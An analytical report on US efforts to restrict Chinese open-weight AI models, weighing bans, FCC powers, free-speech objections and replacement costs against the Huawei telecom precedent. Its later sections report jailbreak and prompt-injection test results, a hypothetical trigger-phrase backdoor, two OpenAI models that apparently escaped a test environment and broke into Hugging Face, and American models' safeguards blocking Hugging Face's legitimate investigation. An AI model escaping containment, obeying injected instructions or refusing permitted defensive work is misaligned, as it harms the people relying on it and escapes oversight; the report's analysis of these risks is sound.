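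**Systematic testing.** The chairmen want the government to evaluate Chinese models routinely. The telecom precedent has no close counterpart to this, since equipment authorization tests check for radio interference and the FCC listed Huawei without testing its equipment for security. Government testing of Chinese models has already begun. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below other frontier models in cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Regular tests would let the government judge each model separately, whereas a Covered List entry for a company applies whether or not a particular device is dangerous.

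**An American alternative.** Rip-and-replace paid carriers to buy equipment that other suppliers already made. The chairmen think no American open-weight model yet matches the Chinese ones' combination of price, performance and flexibility, so they want a national effort to develop one. In the ranking they cite, the best American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese models. The nearest telecom precedent is the $1.5 billion that Congress provided in 2022, outside the Secure Networks Act, to develop wireless network equipment that works with other suppliers' equipment. Private money is already going into American open-weight models. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released its first such model in October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

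### Bans in force and before Congress

Congress has enacted one ban on Chinese AI in defense work, and members have proposed several wider bans. The table gives the latest known status of each measure.

| Measure | Status | Who is bound | What it bars | Who decides what is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, section 1532 | Law since December 2025 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their defense work | AI from DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer | Congress named both; the defense secretary may extend the ban |
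| Senate defense bill for fiscal year 2027, section 1651 | In the Senate committee's version, October 2026 | The Pentagon | Models from a wider set of Chinese developers, and derivative models | Congress, which would name the developers |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced October 1, 2026 | Federal agencies | Models from "foreign entities of concern", and software that relies on them | Congress sets the category; the White House budget office writes the rules |
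| No Adversarial AI Act | Introduced June 2025 | Federal agencies | AI from foreign adversaries, with exceptions | The Federal Acquisition Security Council |
| Open-model bill of September 2026 | Advancing in Congress, September 2026 | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing | Not applicable |

LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the DeepSeek ban with the earlier procurement ban on Huawei and ZTE. The DeepSeek ban is considerably narrower. The earlier ban, section 889, stops agencies from contracting with a firm that uses the listed equipment, even if the firm uses it only for work unrelated to the contract. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, bars a contractor from using DeepSeek "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon, but the contractor can still use it for other customers.

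Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of DeepSeek's AI from its systems. It also directed the defense secretary to consider excluding AI from other companies, including any company based in China, if the secretary found that they posed a national security risk. Contractors would then have to stop using that AI in defense work. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, military operations and mission-critical functions.

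The enacted ban covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" to it, but does not mention models that another company builds from DeepSeek's weights. The Senate provision would explicitly cover derivative models, including, according to Zhou, those made by further training, distillation, compressing a model's parameters or merging models. Its list of developers includes Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. Composer 2 would therefore seem to be covered, even though an American company makes and sells it.

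The House passed its version of the 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing that text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The two chambers must agree on a single text before section 1651 can become law.

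Two bills would extend the exclusion to the whole federal government. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would require agencies to remove covered AI from their existing systems and stop buying software that relies on it. The bill makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar introduced with the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, more closely resembles the Covered List because it would create a public list that officials keep up to date. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would draw up that list, and it is also one of the bodies whose determinations can put equipment on the Covered List. The No Adversarial AI Act had evidently not become law by November 2026, when Moolenaar was still recommending a federal bar.

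The open-model bill instead aims to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Section 1532 provides no money for switching, and Zhou describes none in the Senate provision or the China FIREWALL Act. Contractors and software vendors would have to absorb the cost or pass it on in their prices. In the telecom program, by contrast, the FCC required removal only if Congress funded reimbursement.

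Of the three companies the committees examined, Anysphere has the most to lose from these measures, because agencies and their contractors might want to buy Cursor. Airbnb could still legally use Qwen to answer guests under all of the measures.

### Proposals within the executive branch

Some officials have tried to go further and discourage private companies from using Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four such efforts in 2025, based on unnamed sources:

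- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to the companies on it.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory about the developers.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
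- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models under its powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. None of the proposals, as Axios described them, included payments to companies that switched.

Zhipu was already on the Entity List, and people could still download its newest model. This suggests that a designation would not cut off unlicensed American access to a developer's models, although one of Axios' sources said it effectively would. A designation could make it harder for a developer to obtain American chips and might deter customers, but it does not withdraw weights already published.

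The supply-chain rules would probably have had a more direct effect. The Commerce Department used them to ban sales of Kaspersky software in 2024. A Commerce finding can also lead to a Covered List entry, but only for communications equipment and services, so the FCC could not add an AI model just because Commerce had found it dangerous.

The success of Kimi K3 revived interest in restrictions in July 2026, but the administration remained reluctant to restrict open models in general. The White House's AI framework, published that summer, relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over the distillation allegations.

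Companies may change their behavior even without a formal ban. One source told Axios to expect procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. The committees have already applied some of that pressure by investigating three well-known companies and publishing their findings.

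## Whether the Huawei comparison fits AI models

The FCC could not use the Covered List to make Airbnb stop running Qwen. The list covers communications equipment and services, and its main sanction is refusing to authorize equipment, but downloading a model file requires no such authorization.

### What the Covered List could reach

The Secure Networks Act's definitions, printed after the U.S. Code's *NTIA program for preventing future vulnerabilities*, limit the Covered List to equipment and services "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", which roughly means broadband. The FCC's definition, in the eCFR's *Definitions*, covers equipment and services that are used in fixed and mobile broadband networks and that include or use electronic components.

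Both definitions seem to exclude a model that Airbnb uses to answer guests, though they might cover one that a carrier uses to manage network traffic. In practice, the definitions may not limit the FCC much, because the list now includes drones and solar inverters, which have little to do with providing broadband. If a national security agency made a determination against Qwen, the FCC might list it and leave Alibaba to object.

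Even if the FCC listed a Chinese AI model, little would change for most users. A carrier could not spend an FCC subsidy on the model, but Airbnb could keep it on its servers without FCC approval. The FCC faced this limit in 2025, when it considered listing automated driving systems from companies under Chinese or Russian control. It proposed not to apply the authorization ban to those systems because they do not typically involve radio devices, according to the law firm Wiley's *How the FCC’s Public Notice on Connected Vehicle Technologies*. The August 2026 version of the list did not include the systems.

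The FCC could more easily restrict AI software that is built into a device. The Kaspersky entry on the Covered List includes equipment that integrates the company's antivirus software, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Status of the List* (2025). If an authorized body made a similar determination about DeepSeek, the FCC could presumably refuse to approve a new router that came with a DeepSeek model installed, but the owner of another router could still add the model later. In its comments to the FCC, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) describes the Kaspersky listing as the commission's only successful attempt to list a software product.

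The entry for robots mentions AI only to define the product. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers foreign-produced mobile robots that are controlled by software, including AI models. The entry therefore covers a Korean robot running an American model, but apparently not an American-made robot running Qwen.

The FCC's rule on components from listed companies currently applies only to hardware, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, but the commission could go further. Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box* reports that the FCC declined for now to include software and firmware because it had too little evidence. In its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the commission asked for comments on software from listed companies and on requiring a software bill of materials. The Foundation for Defense of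 Democracies supports both ideas. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list, so the first AI models affected would probably be Huawei's.

### The First Amendment objection

A law against publishing or downloading weights would also face a constitutional objection. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition under export law, until a federal court ruled that source code is protected speech and the government backed down. PolisPandit, in *Banning What Beats Us*, calls this the closest legal precedent for controlling published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, also treats the protection of code as a real constraint. It quotes the Commerce Department's explanation for exempting published weights from an earlier export rule. The department based that exemption on economic and social benefits, so it could change its mind without any change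 in constitutional law.

The main reply is that weights are not much like source code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mostly as instructions for a machine. People don't read a model's billions of weights to find out what its developer thinks. The encryption ruling was about source code, so a court would have to decide whether to extend it to weights.

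In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) suspects that a true download ban would be unlawful and says this is why Congress has so far acted only through government purchasing. Another possible reason is that purchasing rules are easier to pass. The chairmen's proposal mostly avoids the legal problem, because a rule about which models a federal contractor may use in its government work does not stop anyone from publishing or reading anything.

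A ban also faces the practical objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. This is a good objection to a ban meant to keep the models from hackers, but a poor one to the chairmen's proposal, because federal contractors and power companies are legitimate companies and would mostly comply.

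### Tracing a model

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. They concede that finding these derivative models is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment".

They present this as a reason to act early, which is right, since every new derivative makes the search longer. But it also makes any exclusion harder to enforce, because a company that buys software may not know which model is inside it, and its supplier may not know either if the model came from another supplier.

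A company can track the models it downloads itself. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends recording each model's source, version, license, hosting location, owner and file hashes. A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents and used to check whether two copies are identical. It cannot show which model a derivative came from, because any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so an AI bill of materials would have to rely on each developer in the chain to report which model it started from.

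Officials would also have to decide how much alteration makes a model American. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. Telecom had some comparable problems, such as Huawei chips in other companies' devices, but putting a chip in a camera doesn't change who made it. Developers can modify a model gradually until its origin hardly affects its behavior, and there is no obvious point at which it should stop counting as Chinese.

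### Replacing a model in three situations

Suppose first that a company uses a Chinese developer's hosted service, such as DeepSeek's app or Moonshot's paid interface for programmers. The company's requests go to the developer's service, so its network records should show the connection, and it may also have invoices. To replace the service, the company opens an account with another provider, changes the software that sends the requests, and checks that the new model's answers are good enough. Switching might take an afternoon for a simple use. It could take weeks for a complicated one, because instructions written for one model don't always work well with another. If the company can do without the service for a while, it can block the service immediately.

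A company may fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on its own data) and run it on American servers, as Airbnb does with Qwen. The company should be able to find the model if its engineers kept records, but outsiders will see no payments or traffic to China. To replace the model, the company would have to choose another base model, repeat the training, test the result and move the work across. It could reuse its data and usually its servers. It could also run both models on the same requests and compare their answers before switching, which Gogo could not do with its old and new air-to-ground networks.

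DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take up to six months, which gives some idea of how long the slowest replacements might take. The company could replace most of its other models almost at once, so the work involved depends less on the number of models than on how much other software relies on each model's particular behavior.

A model is hardest to find when it is inside a purchased product, such as Composer 2 in Cursor. The customer needs the vendor to disclose the base model or a skilled outsider to recognize it. Once the customer knows, it may be able to choose another model within the product or buy a competing product. The change is harder for Anysphere, which makes Cursor, because it must build a new version on a different base and persuade customers that it is as good. If a vendor refuses to replace the model or goes out of business, a customer may have to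 replace an older product entirely.

The chairmen's estimate of "months of work" to replace derivative models therefore seems reasonable for a difficult system and too high for many others. Carriers have spent much longer, six years or more, replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. They spent much of that time waiting for money, steel and tower crews, and a company changing its model needs no steel or tower crews.

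According to Smalley, the same report warns that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Both estimates could be right if the models spread to thousands of systems, especially in power plants and other places where operators must test changes slowly. But the evidence from DoorDash doesn't support them. Taxpayers would pay for private companies' replacements only if Congress decided to reimburse those companies, as it did for rural carriers.

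### Which risks remain on American servers

The danger depends on how a company uses a Chinese model, as well as on who made it:

| Risk | Developer's hosted service | Open-weight model on the company's American servers | Purchased product with a Chinese base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data reaching China | High | Low | Depends on where the vendor runs the model |
| Hidden or biased behavior | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless the vendor's training removed it |
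| Commercial dependence | The developer can raise prices or end the service | Mainly for newer versions | Falls mostly on the vendor |

The case against hosted services is the simplest. In an earlier report, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" on Americans' data, according to CyberScoop. Running an open-weight model in the United States removes this channel, but some risk to data remains because models come with other files and need software to load them. TechRepublic mentions a flaw in a widely used loading program that let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code. Ordinary security measures can deal with this, and files from unknown American sources need them just as much.

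Hidden or biased behavior is harder to deal with, since it is in the weights and remains wherever the model is run. The best public test results concern weak safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested DeepSeek models in 2025. When its testers used a jailbreak, wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. TechRepublic, which reports these figures, cautions that they apply only to the versions tested.

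Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions, according to a June 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Washington Times, 2026). An attacker might, for example, put such instructions in an email that a company's AI assistant will read. This is a problem for a business whose assistant reads messages from strangers, even if the model runs on an American server. But the result looks more like poor safety training than sabotage, and it is weak evidence about other Chinese models such as Qwen.

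The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption of Chinese AI systems spreads security flaws and the Communist Party's ideology even if Beijing does nothing. That may be true, but the harm depends on the task. A model's slant on Taiwan matters a great deal in a school's history software but hardly at all when a hotel uses the model to summarize guest complaints.

Government tests in 2026, such as those of Kimi K3 and Zhipu's newest model, focused more on how the models could help hackers. The chairmen add that an American developer found that Zhipu's model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. None of these results shows that a model would harm the company using it.

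The chairmen also argue, fairly, that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A developer could in principle train a model to act normally until a prompt contained a particular phrase, and a tester who never tried the phrase would see nothing wrong. The comparison with Huawei is closest here, because no test could fully clear a model and a buyer would have to decide whether to trust the developer.

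Huawei could send software updates to equipment it had already sold, whereas a model developer such as Alibaba cannot change a file that someone has already downloaded. The developer would have to plant any flaw before release, without knowing exactly who would use the model or what for, and hope that the flaw survived each customer's further training.

### American substitutes

Rural carriers could buy replacement equipment from other established suppliers, although it cost more. American companies can also replace Chinese models with open-weight models from Nvidia, Google, the Allen Institute, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI or France's Mistral. But quality is a problem, since the best American open-weight model came only tenth in the independent ranking that the chairmen cite, according to Bot Mutiny. A general ranking may exaggerate this problem for a company that only wants to summarize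 support calls, since the tenth-best model may do that well enough.

The price of replacing a Chinese model depends on which American model replaces it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* says Kimi K3 was dramatically cheaper than comparable American models, but K3's closest American competitors are mainly closed models, which customers can rent but not download. The weights of American open models are usually free too, so a company that switched from Qwen to one of them would mostly pay for engineers' time, and for extra computing if the new model needed more of it for the same work. K3 is free to download but expensive to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

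A closed American model could replace a Chinese one in many systems. It may be least suitable for the organizations the chairmen most want to protect, because some of their data is too sensitive to send to an outside vendor. Those organizations could run a weaker American open model, pay a willing vendor to install a closed model on their own servers, or do without. This is a good reason to develop better American open models before imposing a broad ban, or at least to allow waivers until those models are available. According to a separate Just Security article, restricting American open-weight development would only push users toward Chinese models.

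### The case for acting early

Sharma makes the best argument from the telecom precedent, although she rejects much of how Washington uses it. In her view, China's power came from being the supplier that countries had to return to, not from backdoors in Huawei's equipment. In 2006, for example, Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit from ZTE to build its national network. It gained many new mobile subscribers but came to depend on ZTE so heavily that it later brought in Huawei, another Chinese supplier, to recover some bargaining power.

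She thinks open-weight models could work the same way. The first model is free and the user can keep it forever, but will want the next one. By then the user may have engineers trained on the Chinese model, software written for it, and perhaps Chinese cloud services or chips running it. The supplier can then charge more. Kimi K3's license already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate with Moonshot, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting exports of its developers' most advanced weights.

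If Sharma is right, excluding Chinese models is easiest now. She says dependence on them is still shallow, because a government ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is free to leave. Each year of building around Qwen could make leaving harder. But her strongest examples come from countries that buy Chinese infrastructure along with the models. Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, so it has avoided most of that infrastructure. Sharma also says the Huawei comparison doesn't hold for model weights on their own, and that within the United States it supports only government purchasing lists and the inspection of both open and closed models.

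Michael O'Rielly takes a harder line in Fierce Network's *Open AI models are essential for US national security*. He says China is using cheap open models as it once used cheap 5G equipment, and that Chinese AI products contain "embedded remote access points" for spying. O'Rielly was an FCC commissioner from 2013 through 2020, when the commission acted against Huawei. He now runs a consulting firm, heads the Media Institute, and has positions at the Hudson Institute and the Free State Foundation, among others.

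He offers no evidence for the claim about spying, and it is hard to see how a file of weights alone could give anyone remote access to a computer. His experience makes him a good witness on how telecom companies came to regret buying from Huawei, but it doesn't show what is inside a Chinese model. His main recommendation, that the government support American open models, is milder than his warning, and even opponents of a ban could accept it.

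### The case against exclusion

In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter against broad restrictions. Just Security reports that 179 companies signed at first and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Sharma reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others signed. The signatories asked the government to let American developers keep using open models that anyone in the world can already get, subject to "proportionate safeguards".

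Many signers would profit from that access. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models from any developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers to run these models, and smaller companies save money by building on models they did not have to train. The support of OpenAI and Google is a little more persuasive because they sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, which gave them some reason to stay silent.

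Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants policies to prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models. Lawfare points out that good open-weight models hurt the leading American developers' business, and cites an anonymous source who told Axios that those companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban. Both sides have a financial interest, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but doesn't make either side wrong.

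Just Security proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, American and Chinese, for cyber and biological risks and for loss of human control, and keeping those that fail off the market. This would be fairer than exclusion by nationality, and it would catch a dangerous American model that the chairmen's bar would miss. It would help less with flaws that tests cannot find or with dependence on a foreign supplier.

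The most concrete argument against a ban comes from a cyberattack in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main repository of open models. According to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), Hugging Face first tried to investigate by giving the attack data to leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own computers. Sherman argues that a ban would have left Hugging Face less able to defend itself.

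He is right about a general ban. The incident is weaker evidence against the chairmen's narrower proposal, which apparently would not have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM on its own network. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself without a vendor's restrictions, so an American open model might have worked just as well if a good enough one had been available. But a power company under attack could face the same problem, and the proposed bar might cover it. The company would need permission to use a Chinese model for defense before an attack began, because it could hardly wait for a waiver during one.
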